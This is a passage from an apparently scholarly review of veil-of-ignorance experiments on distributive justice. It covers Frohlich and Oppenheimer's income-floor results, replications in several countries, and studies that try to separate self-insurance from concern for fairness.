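A third variant dealt with the worry that participants might talk about fairness to please the experimenters. The experimenters removed every reference to justice from the booklet, replaced "principles" with "rules", and presented the experiment as a study of how committees divide gains and losses among their members.

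The table gives the choices in every variant, including the sessions in which participants went on to do paid work.

| Type of session | Floor constraint | Maximise average | Range constraint | Maximise floor | No agreement | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| Losses | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Larger spread | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Larger spread and losses | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
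| No mention of justice | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Followed by paid work | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 63 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 88 |

The floor constraint was the top choice in every variant. Thirty groups faced losses, a larger spread or both, and none chose to maximise the floor, so the changes did not have the effect Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected.

The losses may have had the opposite effect. Five of the 16 groups that faced losses with the ordinary spread maximised the average, compared with one of the 27 standard groups that reached agreement. If the losses made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. This evidence is only suggestive, because nearly half of those 27 groups were Polish while all the groups facing losses were North American, and because the table allows many other comparisons.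 A plausible explanation is that people often take risks in the hope of avoiding a loss, as Tversky and Kahneman also found, and maximising the average is the riskier choice.

The larger spread was a weak test of the objection that the stakes were too low, because it applied only to the individual choices, where lowering an income by $10,000 cost a participant one dollar. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubt that much higher stakes would have changed the results, since most groups talked about rules for a society and seemed to take the task seriously. Their guess is reasonable, but their experiments can't confirm it.

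The sessions without the word "justice" are also hard to interpret. Four of the six groups chose a floor constraint, so participants evidently did not need moral language to choose one. But besides removing the moral language, the experimenters dropped the opening remarks about luck and redistribution and added a reminder that the poorest person "might be you". If the results had differed, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

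To check whether the variants mattered, Frohlich and Oppenheimer compared the average floor that groups set under different conditions. They had not run every variant at every site, so they limited each comparison to groups from one or two places, and this left very few groups:

| Comparison | Groups | Average floors |
|---|---|---|
| Justice mentioned or not (Maryland) | 4 and 4 | $12,125 and $12,413 |
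| Gains or losses (Manitoba) | 7 and 6 | $10,357 and $10,167 |
| Ordinary or larger spread, gains (Maryland) | 4 and 6 | $12,125 and $9,770 |
| Ordinary or larger spread, losses (Florida) | 3 and 4 | $10,667 and $10,000 |
| Gains or losses, larger spread (Maryland and Florida) | 6 and 4 | $9,770 and $10,000 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but with so few groups, only a very large difference would have been. In Maryland, groups that had seen the larger spread set floors about $2,400 lower on average, a fifth below the ordinary figure, and even this difference was not significant. The variants show that the floor constraint stays popular when the presentation changes, but they can't rule out moderate effects on what groups choose or how high they set the floor.

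Frohlich and Oppenheimer also admit that their instructions may have contained cues they did not notice. They did not use a double-blind design, in which the people running the sessions would not have known what the study was testing. The booklet's description of maximising the floor may have put some people off, since it said this principle "considers only the welfare of the worst-off individual". The descriptions of the floor and range constraints included no similar remark. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that they had not foreseen the success of a floor without a ceiling, so they could hardly have written the booklet to produce it.

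### Replications

The Polish sessions began as a replication of the North American experiments, and Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa published them separately in *Principles of Distributive Justice* (1991). Frohlich and Oppenheimer include the Polish results in their totals, so the two publications should not count as independent evidence. Nine of the 13 Warsaw groups that agreed on a principle (69 per cent) chose a floor constraint, compared with 54 of the 68 North American groups (79 per cent). Polish participants also ranked the floor constraint highest individually and maximising the floor lowest. Lissowski and colleagues conclude that distributive justice involves more than the welfare of the poorest.

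Jackson and Hill (1995), in *A Fair Share*, repeated the experiment with Australian university students. Their participants also agreed on principles and gave little support to maximising the floor. But they were less confident than the Americans and changed their minds as the experiment went on. This difference matters even though both groups rejected the same principle, because Frohlich and Oppenheimer took growing confidence as a sign that participants were reaching a considered judgement. Jackson and Hill conclude that no simple principle captures people's complex ideas of justice.

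Bond and Park ran a related test in South Korea and the United States in 1991, and de la Cruz-Doña and Martina ran one in the Philippines in 2000. In *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, Teng, Wang and Yang list both among the experiments with a unanimity rule and find that experiments behind a veil have generally not supported the difference principle.

*Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* uses a larger and more varied sample of 94 American groups, with participants aged 18 to 78 and an average age of nearly 28. Some groups decided by majority rule and others had to be unanimous. The researchers replaced "maximise the average income" with "no taxes or redistribution", which makes the political meaning of that option much plainer. The individual rankings still resemble the earlier ones. Eleven per cent of participants put maximising the floor first and 16 per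 cent put no redistribution first. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants first read the principles, 10 per cent preferred to maximise the floor and 20 per cent to maximise the average.

One related experiment did produce strong support for the difference principle. Teng and colleagues report that Herne and Suojanen (2004) made it very costly for a group to end without unanimous agreement. Without a veil, 60 per cent of participants followed the difference principle, but few did behind a veil. A person who knows they will be the worst-off has a reason to hold out for a higher minimum, and the others have a reason to give in when failing to agree is costly for everyone.

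## What the veil hides and what still shows through

A veil can hide which position a person will occupy, how likely each position is, and who the person is, including their values. Rawls's veil hides all three. Harsanyi's hides only the position and gives the chooser an equal chance of occupying each one. Most experiments hide the position, and some also hide the odds.

Hiding only people's positions is enough to change what they choose. Bjerk (2016, *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance*) asked participants how much of a group's earnings to redistribute, either before or after they learned their own earnings. Before they knew, over 85 per cent proposed some redistribution, usually a modest amount, and fewer than 10 per cent proposed complete redistribution. Once they knew, most proposals were at one extreme or the other, and only about 30 per cent fell in between.

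Imagining a veil can also reduce bias. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) studied the dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic over whether younger patients should have priority for scarce ventilators. People's own ages give them a stake in the answer, and reasoning from behind an imagined veil reduced the resulting bias.

### Known and hidden odds

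Rawls excludes probabilities because his parties have no evidence for them, but an experimenter can easily supply that evidence by accident. *Biases in choices about fairness* points out that the percentage of people in each position is also the chooser's chance of ending up there. If participants learn that a tenth of a society is poor and that a random draw will decide their place in it, they know they have a one-in-ten chance of being poor.

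Many experimenters simply state the odds, for example by giving each participant an even chance of being the person who divides some money or the person who receives it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer were less open. For the four choices that participants made individually for money, they fixed the chance of each income class in advance but did not disclose it, and they warned that it would vary from one situation to the next. They did, however, show the average income of each distribution. These are the figures for the first situation, with a final column that participants did not see:

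| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $28,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 | 10% |
| Medium high | $25,000 | $30,000 | $29,000 | $22,000 | 20% |
| Medium | $20,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 | $19,000 | 40% |
| Medium low | $15,000 | $15,000 | $27,000 | $16,000 | 20% |
| Low | $12,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 | 10% |
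| Average | $20,000 | $23,500 | $26,000 | $19,000 | |

The chances in the last column follow from the averages. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances of the five classes, from high to low, each average gives one equation. The chances must also add up to one, so there are five equations for five unknowns (with incomes in thousands of dollars):

$$\begin{aligned}
28p_1+25p_2+20p_3+15p_4+12p_5&=20\\
35p_1+30p_2+25p_3+15p_4+10p_5&=23.5\\
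30p_1+29p_2+28p_3+27p_4+6p_5&=26\\
25p_1+22p_2+19p_3+16p_4+13p_5&=19\\
p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4+p_5&=1
\end{aligned}$$

The only solution is 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent. Probably no student worked this out during a session, but they could quickly make a rough estimate from distribution 3. Its average is $26,000, while the lowest class receives $6,000 and nobody receives more than $30,000, so at most a sixth of the population can be in the lowest class. Participants who noticed this could reason much as Harsanyi recommends. Their veil was thicker than Harsanyi's but much thinner than Rawls's.

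In the group decision, the main unknown was the distribution of payoffs. With five payoffs for five members, participants could reasonably assume that they had a one-in-five chance of getting the best and the same chance of getting the worst, but they could not tell how large either would be.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer hid the odds more thoroughly in the sessions with paid work. Participants knew that their earnings would depend on how well they did at a task, but not whether the task would be physical, mathematical, verbal or something else. One participant was fairly confident of earning a good income in society but pointed out that the group didn't know which skills would count in the experiment. This participant wanted a system that would guarantee everyone some money.

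The groups that faced an unknown task still mostly chose a floor constraint. When they named a dollar figure for the floor, it averaged $10,750, close to the $9,900 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer found in earlier sessions without work. Hiding the odds did not push groups towards maximising the floor, although one might expect it to if Rawls and Harsanyi differed only over probabilities. But the comparison is imperfect, because the work sessions did not include the four individual choices for money, and some of their groups decided by majority rule.

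### Thick and thin veils

*The Prince and the Pauper* (Leong, 2014) set out to test the thickness of the veil directly. Its 195 respondents imagined being one of two identical twins separated at birth. Twin A grows up in a rich neighbourhood, goes to a good school and gets a well-paid job. Twin B grows up in a poor neighbourhood, drops out of school and struggles to make ends meet. The twins then get the chance to exchange positions, and respondents were asked whether the exchange would be fair.

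When respondents did not know which twin they were and were given no odds, 60 per cent called the exchange fair. Only 16 per cent did when they knew they were the rich twin, compared with 72 per cent when they knew they were the poor twin. Respondents who did not know their position were therefore closer to the poor twin's view than to the rich twin's.

Leong also asked how the twins should divide $1 million that belongs to the rich twin, this time stating the chance that the respondent was that twin. The percentages choosing each division were as follows:

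| Rich twin gets | Poor twin gets | 20% chance of being rich | 50% chance of being rich | 80% chance of being rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | 65% | 34% | 24% |
| $1 million | $0 | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | 24% | 22% | 55% |
| $200,000 | $800,000 | 8% | 40% | 15% |

Maximin selects the equal split whatever the odds, because every other division leaves one twin with less than $500,000. Support for the equal split fell from 65 to 24 per cent as the chance of being rich rose, which means many respondents were not following maximin. They weren't simply maximising their expected money either. With a 20 per cent chance of being rich, giving the poor twin $800,000 has the highest expected value for the respondent, 0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $800,000 = $680,000, but only 8 per cent chose it. With an 80 per cent chance, leaving everything with the rich twin is worth $800,000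 on average, but only 6 per cent chose that.

The answers at even odds are the most puzzling. All four divisions are then worth $500,000 on average, and only the equal split carries no risk. Anyone who is at all risk-averse and cares only about their own payoff should choose it, as should anyone who follows maximin. Only about a third did. Another 40 per cent gave $800,000 to the poor twin, nearly twice as many as gave $800,000 to the rich twin, although the two gambles are the same for the respondent. Perhaps some wanted to make up for the poor twin's hard start in life, a reason of fairness that neither theorist's calculation includes.

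Leong describes the veil as very thick when the chance of being rich is 20 per cent and very thin when it is 80 per cent. This is confusing, because both figures give the respondent the same amount of information, and even odds leave the most uncertainty. Leong always stated the odds when asking respondents how to divide the money, so the study can't show whether people divide it differently when the odds are unknown. A version of the question about exchanging places gave no odds, but it involved only two twins, so respondents could easily have assumed an even chance. Leong deliberately did not pay respondents according to their answers, on the grounds that payment might bias their judgements of fairness.

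Ogami, Taniguchi and Shibutani (2018) use "thin veil" differently, for a situation in which people know how a society distributes income but not who they are in it, or how talented or rich they are. In their conjoint experiment, respondents judged imaginary societies that differed in several ways at once, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents preferred a higher lowest income to a higher average income. This shows that they gave the lowest income a lot of weight, but not that they would follow maximin and sacrifice any amount of average income to raise it.

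Inoue and colleagues (2021), in *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work*, used online survey experiments to compare different conceptions of the veil and to study the effect of Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. Their respondents supported the difference principle, which almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose. But the respondents' support did not follow the reasoning of either Rawls or Harsanyi. Inoue and colleagues argue that any account of impartial reasoning has to consider loss aversion (minding a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain) and "perceived luckiness" (how lucky people think they are).

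If people's sense of their own luck affects what they choose, the veil has not hidden everything it was supposed to hide. Rawls's parties know nothing about their own psychology, so none of them could feel luckier than the rest. *Optimal inequality behind the veil of ignorance* lists several things that affect the results of such studies, including the thickness of the veil, people's backgrounds, and whether respondents will live in the society or are only judging it from outside. Inoue's study surveyed people online, while Frohlich and Oppenheimer had students negotiate face to face over money, so the contrast between their results can't be attributed to the veil alone.

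### Did participants' identities affect the principle?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer saw that participants might use what they knew about themselves to guess where they would end up, or might favour principles that suited their real lives. One participant told the group about plans to be "making a hell of a lot of money" after age fifty.

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they try to make an algorithm fair by withholding information from it, because that information can still affect the results through other data closely related to it. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, describe an algorithm that identified patients for extra care without data on their race. It used past spending on health care to measure how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on caring for Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally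 ill White patients.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested for such an influence with a questionnaire on participants' backgrounds and attitudes. They reasoned that if different kinds of people chose different principles, none could be called the impartial choice. They first checked that their participants were varied enough for a meaningful test. The Polish students were about two years older than the North Americans, paid for university differently, and were less likely to have come for the money. They also favoured redistribution more, scoring 15.3 on average on an index from 4 to 20, compared with 13.3 in North America.

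The researchers then averaged the answers within each group and used a logit model, a statistical method for predicting choices among several options, to test whether these averages predicted the group's principle. None of the background variables predicted it, but members' rankings of the principles just before the discussion did. Frohlich and Oppenheimer took this as reassurance that the groups were expressing their members' views and not just responding to the experimental procedure.

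Finding no effect of background is weak evidence that there was none. Nearly four in five groups chose the same principle, so fewer than 20 made a different choice that background could help explain. Averaging within groups also hides differences between people. If students join groups of five at random, the group averages vary less than half as much as the students do.

The evidence that choices did not differ between countries is also weaker than it first looks. Frohlich and Oppenheimer report no significant difference between the principles chosen in Poland and North America under standard conditions, but they leave out the one group that maximised the floor. With that group included, nine of 13 Warsaw groups chose a floor constraint, compared with all 14 North American groups. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The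 shorter discussions in Warsaw might explain the difference.

Individual rankings offer a better test because there are several hundred of them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that people's backgrounds had small effects on these rankings. More conservative participants, for instance, were somewhat more likely to favour maximising the average. The best combination of background variables explained 3.5 per cent of the variance in initial support for maximising the average and 2.9 per cent for the floor constraint, so nearly all of the differences between participants had some other source. These figures support the researchers' case better than the result for groups does.

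Attitudes are harder to interpret. Participants who favoured redistribution gave less support to maximising the average, with a correlation of −0.29. Frohlich and Oppenheimer would welcome such a link, because they count these attitudes as preferences that a group's choice ought to reflect. But Rawls's parties would not know their own political values, so on his terms the link means the veil has failed to hide something. In any case, attitudes predicted a group's choice of principle poorly. Frohlich and Oppenheimer call them a significant predictor in one place and a nearly significant one in another.

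Participants may also share a bias, which comparing them with one another cannot reveal. If they all leaned the same way because they were students, or because they lived in societies that already had some welfare provision, their choices would agree and the differences between them would not predict what they chose, just as if they were impartial.

### How high to set the floor

Groups that agreed on a floor constraint chose very different floors, from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. The 61 groups that named a dollar figure were distributed as follows:

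| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 | $2,608 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 | $3,901 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 | $4,413 |

The three North American sites do not differ significantly. Eleven groups chose exactly $10,000, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe as a hypothetical poverty level. The Warsaw floors are nearly twice as high on average.

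Demographic and economic background again predicted nothing, but attitudes to redistribution now explained 44 per cent of the variance in the floors. Each extra point on a group's average score went with a floor about $1,900 higher. Attitudes and location together explained 57 per cent. The two explanations overlap, since the figures in the table imply that location alone accounts for about 45 per cent, almost all of it because of Warsaw. But attitudes also predicted the floor among the North American groups, with a correlation of 0.53, so they were not just standing in for nationality.

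Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that impartial people agree on the form of the principle and then bargain over the level of the income floor. In their view, people with different values can reasonably strike different balances between need, earnings and incentives. They also argue that a fair floor must fit its society, and use the example of a medieval village to show this. A society with an average income of $20,000 a head can afford a much higher floor than one with $300, and they expect a fair floor to be lower in China than in the United States.

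What a society can afford does not explain the Polish results, although it is a sensible basis for adjusting a floor. Poland was poorer than the United States or Canada, yet its students chose higher floors. All the groups were also supposed to be choosing for a society of moderate scarcity, not for their own country. And differences between societies can't explain why North American groups with different political attitudes chose different floors. The part of the defence based on people's values fits the data better, but accepting it means accepting that the amount depends on who is choosing.

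The high Polish figures may have a simpler explanation. Every Warsaw floor is twelve times a round number: 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 1,800 or 2,000. The groups were probably thinking in monthly incomes, and since people in Warsaw earned and spent zlotys, they may have had little idea what a yearly income in dollars would buy. Nine groups are too few to separate this from a real preference for a higher minimum.

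The spread of floors also makes the agreement on a principle less impressive. Five groups set a floor of $6,000 or less, which would not have ruled out any distribution in the four paid situations of the standard booklet, so their principle would have worked there exactly like maximising the average. Another 19 groups set a floor of at least $13,000, which in most of those situations had the same effect as maximising the floor. These included eight of the nine Warsaw groups but only 11 of the 52 in North America. So although most groups in both places voted for a floor constraint, the Warsaw groups may have wanted something much closer to the difference principle.

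The evidence indicates fairly widespread agreement among these students that there should be a guaranteed minimum income, with no limit on incomes above it. How much protection the minimum should give was still a political question, which participants answered partly from the political views they already held. Two Maryland groups tied the minimum to the average income instead of naming a dollar figure. If experimenters asked every group to do this, they could find out whether groups that chose different dollar amounts have some agreement about the share the poorest should receive.

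## Whether choosers are insuring themselves or being fair

Someone who votes for an income floor behind a veil may want to protect the poor, or may only want protection in case they turn out to be poor. The vote looks the same either way. For a purely selfish person who could land in any position, a distribution of income is a lottery, and a guaranteed minimum is insurance against a bad draw. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's discussions, some participants worried about people who can't afford food, and others worried about leaving the experiment with nothing.

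Rawls and Harsanyi deliberately assumed that choosers are self-interested. The veil makes a self-interested chooser consider everyone's position, so they did not need to assume that the chooser is also kind or fair-minded. Doing so would have taken for granted part of the morality they were trying to explain.

Real participants may care about each other. If they do, other people's interests count twice in their choices, once because they might end up in those people's place and again because they care about them. A vote for a floor would then partly reflect moral views that participants already held, so it would not show what a self-interested person would choose without knowing their position.

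Ignoring people's concern for others can also mislead. Some economists have dismissed the difference principle on the grounds that only an infinitely risk-averse person would choose it, but that follows only if people care only about their own payoff.

### Separating the two motives

Researchers usually offer people the same payoffs in different settings. Suppose one option pays €8 in one position and €2 in another, while a second pays €4 in both.

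| Setting | Unequal option | Equal option | What can affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gamble | An even chance of €8 or €2 for the chooser, and nothing for anyone else | €4 for the chooser | Attitude to risk |
| Division without risk | €8 for one person and €2 for another, in known positions | €4 each | Concern for others, plus self-interest if the chooser is one of the two |
| Veil | €8 for one person and €2 for the other, with an even chance of being either | €4 each | Attitude to risk and concern for others |

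A chooser faces the same chances of the same sums in the private gamble and behind the veil. If someone takes the unequal option in the gamble but the equal one behind the veil, the presence of the other person must have changed their choice.

Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a person's choices in the first two settings determine their choice in the third. They begin with a division without risk and find its selfish equivalent, the sum that the chooser would like just as much if everyone else received nothing. They then replace each possible result behind the veil with its selfish equivalent. This leaves a private gamble, which the chooser's attitude to risk can settle. If (*a*, *b*) means *a* for the chooser and *b* for the other person, and *s*(*a*, *b*) is its selfish equivalent, then with even chances

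$$\tfrac12(a,b)+\tfrac12(b,a)\;\sim\;\tfrac12\,s(a,b)+\tfrac12\,s(b,a)$$

where ∼ means "is exactly as good as".

For example, suppose someone values a division at their own payoff plus the lower of the two payoffs. They value getting €8 while the other person gets €2 at €10, getting €2 while the other gets €8 at €4, and getting €4 each at €8. Behind the veil, the unequal option gives them an even chance of €10 or €4 in value, which averages €7, while the equal option gives them a certain €8. This person chooses equality without being averse to risk. In the private gamble, the same person would take an even chance of €8 or €2, which averages €5, over a certain €4.

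A perfectly selfish person's selfish equivalent is just their own payoff, so they should choose the same in the gamble and behind the veil. The theorem fails for people so spiteful that they would rather everyone had nothing than see others do well, and for people so altruistic that no sum for themselves could make up for others going without.

It also requires that replacing one result in a lottery with another that the chooser likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse. Some views about fairness violate this requirement. A parent with one sweet and two children may not mind which child gets it but still prefer to toss a coin, because the toss gives both a chance. Someone with this view might accept more inequality behind a veil, where everyone has the same chance of the better position, than in a division where the positions are fixed.

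Kariv and Zame conclude that choices behind the veil have no special rational status. If attitudes to risk and to other people are matters of taste, so are the choices that follow from them. Harsanyi could accept the theorem and reply that he was describing how people ought to choose, whatever their tastes. The conclusion is a stronger objection to the idea that an experiment can discover the right principle just by putting people behind a veil.

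Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Yale Law School, who divided money in all three settings. Many of those who gave nothing away when they knew their position made the same choices in the gamble as behind the veil, as the theory predicts, but a substantial number did not. Those people may have cared about something the theory excludes, or they may have chosen inconsistently.

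### With and without a second person

Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, made the comparison with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. A journal published the study in 2010 under the name Schildberg-Hörisch. One position started with 12 points and the other with none, and each point was worth €1. Participants decided how many points to move to the poorer position, knowing that half would be lost. Moving four points left 8 and 2, while moving eight left 4 and 4, which made the positions equal but reduced the total by a third.

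Everyone faced this decision as a private gamble. In addition, 131 of them faced it behind a veil, with an even chance of either position, and the other 36 made it knowing that they had the 12 points. These are the average numbers of points they moved:

| Setting | Participants | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be in the richer position | 36 | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.76 |
| Private gamble | 167 | 3.07 | 3.69 | 2.72 |
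| Veil | 131 | 3.48 | 5.00 | 2.81 |

People moved more than twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were rich. But they moved nearly as much in a gamble that affected nobody else as they did behind the veil, so on average a wish to insure themselves could explain most of what they did there. The remaining difference came from the women, who moved 1.3 points more behind the veil than in the gamble, while the men moved about the same amount in both. Only 40 women took part in the veil setting, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

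Behind the veil, 35 per cent of participants moved more than they had in the gamble, 21 per cent moved less and 44 per cent moved the same amount. Those who moved less may have wanted a larger total for the pair, which is also a way of caring about the other person.

A participant who makes the same choice in the gamble and behind the veil may still care about the other person. Suppose they give the other person's utility the same weight as their own and assume that both of them value money in the same way. They maximise the average of the two utilities in the gamble and the sum behind the veil, so they move the same number of points in both. The method can't distinguish this person, who is close to Harsanyi's ideal, from someone who cares only about themselves. It detects only a concern for equality, or for the total, that goes beyond equal weighting.

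Teng and colleagues report that 13.7 per cent of participants in this experiment followed the difference principle, compared with 9 per cent in a 2005 study by Traub and colleagues. The first figure is correct: 18 of the 131 participants chose the equal split behind the veil, compared with seven of 167 (4.2 per cent) in the gamble. But it includes everyone who chose that split, whatever their reason. Fourteen of the 18 had bought less than full insurance in the gamble, so concern about the other person probably explains why they chose the equal split behind the veil. The 9 per cent comes from a very different task, in which people ranked 12 distributions, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

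Hörisch argues that these 14 people refute the claim that maximin requires infinite risk aversion. They do show that people can choose maximin out of concern for others. But even a selfish person did not need infinite risk aversion to choose the equal split in this experiment. Because participants could move only whole points, constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient of about 4 was enough.

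In *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, Frignani and Ponti (2012) made a similar comparison but reached a different conclusion. They assigned different people to the gamble, the veil and a division in which people knew their position. Each person made 24 choices. The estimates for the gamble and the veil were so similar that Frignani and Ponti thought risk aversion alone could explain people's choices behind the veil.

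*Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (Heufer, Shachat and Xu, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to resolve this conflict. In the 2018 version of the study, 92 students at Xiamen University in China made 40 choices behind a veil and the same 40 as private gambles. Moving money to the poorer position meant losing between 0 and 80 per cent of it. The average difference between the two sets of choices was almost exactly zero, as Frignani and Ponti's conclusion would suggest.

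The average hid large differences between participants. By one test, 33 per cent leaned further towards equality when another person was affected, and 28 per cent leaned further towards a larger total. Another 17 per cent showed no detectable difference, and the rest changed in ways that fit neither description. Since the first two groups nearly cancelled each other out, anyone comparing only averages would have concluded that nobody cared about the other person. Some of this variety may be noise, because under a stricter statistical model only about 30 per cent of participants had a significant leaning in either direction. Even so, these differences are a good reason to prefer experiments in which the same person makes both choices.

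### Before and after people learn their earnings

Bjerk's *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* makes the strongest case for insurance. The main comparison involved 86 UCLA students, who earned money by answering questions in mathematics, trivia and other subjects. The pay for each correct answer varied at random. Each student proposed a rate of redistribution *p* between 0 and 1, and the experimenter put one randomly chosen proposal into effect:

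$$\text{payoff}=(1-p)\times\text{own earnings}+p\times\text{average earnings}$$

The half who proposed a rate before learning their earnings asked for 0.4 on average. Among the half who already knew their earnings, over 70 per cent of those with above-average earnings wanted no redistribution, and nearly 60 per cent of those with below-average earnings wanted complete redistribution. Bjerk infers that those who proposed a rate without knowing their earnings were mainly insuring themselves.

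A minority chose an intermediate rate after learning their earnings, so they were not simply maximising their pay. But most of them had earnings near the average, where the rate makes little difference to take-home pay. Few people gave up much money for equality, and only 6 per cent of those with above-average earnings proposed complete redistribution. The results hardly changed when another 35 students received random earnings instead of earning money by answering questions, so the high earners were not just defending what they had worked for.

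This shows that people often put self-interest ahead of fairness once they know what fairness will cost them. It doesn't show that fairness had no influence behind the veil, where nobody yet knows whether they will have to pay. Someone may sincerely prefer a fair rule and still abandon it when they learn they are rich. A private gamble with the same payoffs would have been a better comparison.

The proposals people made behind the veil are also hard to explain as insurance. Redistribution in this experiment did not reduce the total, so insurance was free. A selfish, risk-averse person who expected to earn about the average should have proposed complete redistribution, but very few people did. Perhaps many expected to do better than average, or thought that people should keep part of what they earn. Hörisch mentions an experiment by Curtis (1979) in which sharing was also free, because participants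 divided a fixed $3 between the higher and lower scorers in a test of motor skill. In that experiment, 52 per cent chose in line with maximin when they did not know which scorer they were, and 13 per cent when they did. The cost of equality may help to explain why so few people chose it in Mannheim, but it can't explain why so few did in Los Angeles.

Bjerk also looked for signs of insurance outside the laboratory. Young Americans move up or down the income distribution more than older ones, by an average of 19 percentiles between the ages of 23 and 25, compared with 10 between 45 and 47. If people want redistribution as insurance, their views should become more extreme as they grow surer of their position. In a national survey, 16 per cent of people aged 60 to 65 chose the answer most opposed to redistribution, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 20 to 25. The answer most in favour of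 it was only slightly more common among the older group, at 22 per cent compared with 17. The pattern fits the insurance explanation, though people's political views could change with age for many other reasons.

### Judges with nothing at stake

Asking people to choose for a group they will not belong to also removes the need for insurance. Traub, Seidl and colleagues (2003), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, had participants judge income distributions both as future members of a society and as umpires with no place in it. Participants knew the odds of each position in one version but not in another.

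When participants did not know the odds, about half were less averse to inequality as umpires than as members, and a quarter were more averse, as one would expect if fear of a bad position had made them cautious as members. When they knew the odds, half were more averse as umpires and a quarter less, so many people accepted more inequality for themselves than they thought right for others. Whether self-interest makes people more or less averse to inequality therefore seems to depend on whether the veil hides the odds. Leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the second-worst position and so on, described people's choices poorly, and expected utility did much better.

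*Chance versus choice*, by Bone, Crosetto and colleagues, reports an experiment at the University of York that compared group members' choices with outsiders'. Members of a group of four could differ in luck and in whether they stayed an extra 20 minutes to fill in a tedious questionnaire. Before any of this happened, 239 participants chose how to share out a fund of £40. They could give each member £10 on top of their income, or use the fund to make everyone's final payment equal. Some participants chose for a group they would belong to. The others knew that if their choice was put into effect, they would leave the group and receive a fixed fee.

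When members differed only in luck, a selfish, risk-averse member had a reason to choose equal payments, and so did anyone who thought luck should not decide incomes. An outsider could have only the second reason. About 60 per cent of all participants chose equal payments in these cases, and Bone and colleagues found no consistent difference between members and outsiders.

This is weak evidence that people were being fair, because the insurance was worth little. Even an unlucky member could count on £10 under either rule. The answers were also noisy. Participants faced two situations in which only luck varied and two in which only effort did, and only about half of them chose consistently within both pairs, compared with about a quarter if they had answered at random. An experiment in which people had a real chance of leaving with nothing would test the insurance motive better.

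Other studies show that people with nothing to gain can give priority to the worst-off. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, participants who divided money among other people passed over the division with the largest total in 73 per cent of their choices. The lowest payoff explained these choices better than the variance, or spread, of all the payoffs. This casts some doubt on Frignani and Ponti's analysis, which used variance to measure aversion to both risk and inequality and could therefore miss a concern for the worst-off person in particular.

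People also show this concern when they allocate harm. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, a 2026 study, asked 68 participants to choose between a heavy harm to one person and a larger total harm spread over a group. They spared the one person in 59 per cent of trials. The participants had no bad outcome of their own to insure against, so these choices reveal a moral preference.

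A brain-imaging study by Kameda and colleagues (2016) suggests that the two motives may not be entirely separate. As *Economics of the community mechanism* describes it, participants divided payoffs among three other people and chose lotteries for themselves, without being told to imagine a veil. Those who followed maximin for others tended to choose lotteries with a better worst outcome, and those who wanted the largest total took riskier but more profitable lotteries. Even people who did not follow maximin tended to look at the lowest payoff in both tasks. When they did, there was activity in the right temporoparietal junction, which researchers associate with taking another person's perspective.

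Heufer and colleagues, by contrast, report that people's social preferences were independent of their risk preferences. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kameda and colleagues compared how people chose for others with how they chose for themselves, while Heufer and colleagues measured how far each person's choice changed when it also affected someone else. A cautious person may choose cautiously for others too, yet be no more likely than a bold person to change their choice when it affects someone else.

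### Did cautious people want a floor?

If people choose a floor as insurance, those who most dislike risk should be the keenest to have one. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their support for a floor constraint. This is a problem for Howe and Roemer's explanation that people choose a floor because they are moderately risk-averse. Most groups did choose a floor, as Howe and Roemer's model predicts, but their explanation of why may be wrong.

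The missing link between risk aversion and choice does not settle whether the students were insuring themselves, however. In the booklet's sample problem, people with widely different degrees of risk aversion would choose the same distribution. If most students fell within that range, differences in risk aversion would not predict their choices, even if all of them were insuring themselves.

The measure of risk aversion matters too. Bjerk asked students how much they would pay for a coin toss that could win them $100, and their answers did not predict how much redistribution they proposed behind the veil. This is some evidence against the conclusion that they were mostly insuring themselves. But a question about an imaginary bet is a crude measure of how someone will treat a few dollars of real earnings, and only 43 students were in the veil condition. The experiments in Mannheim and Xiamen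 avoided the first problem by using the same payoffs for the gamble and the choice behind the veil.

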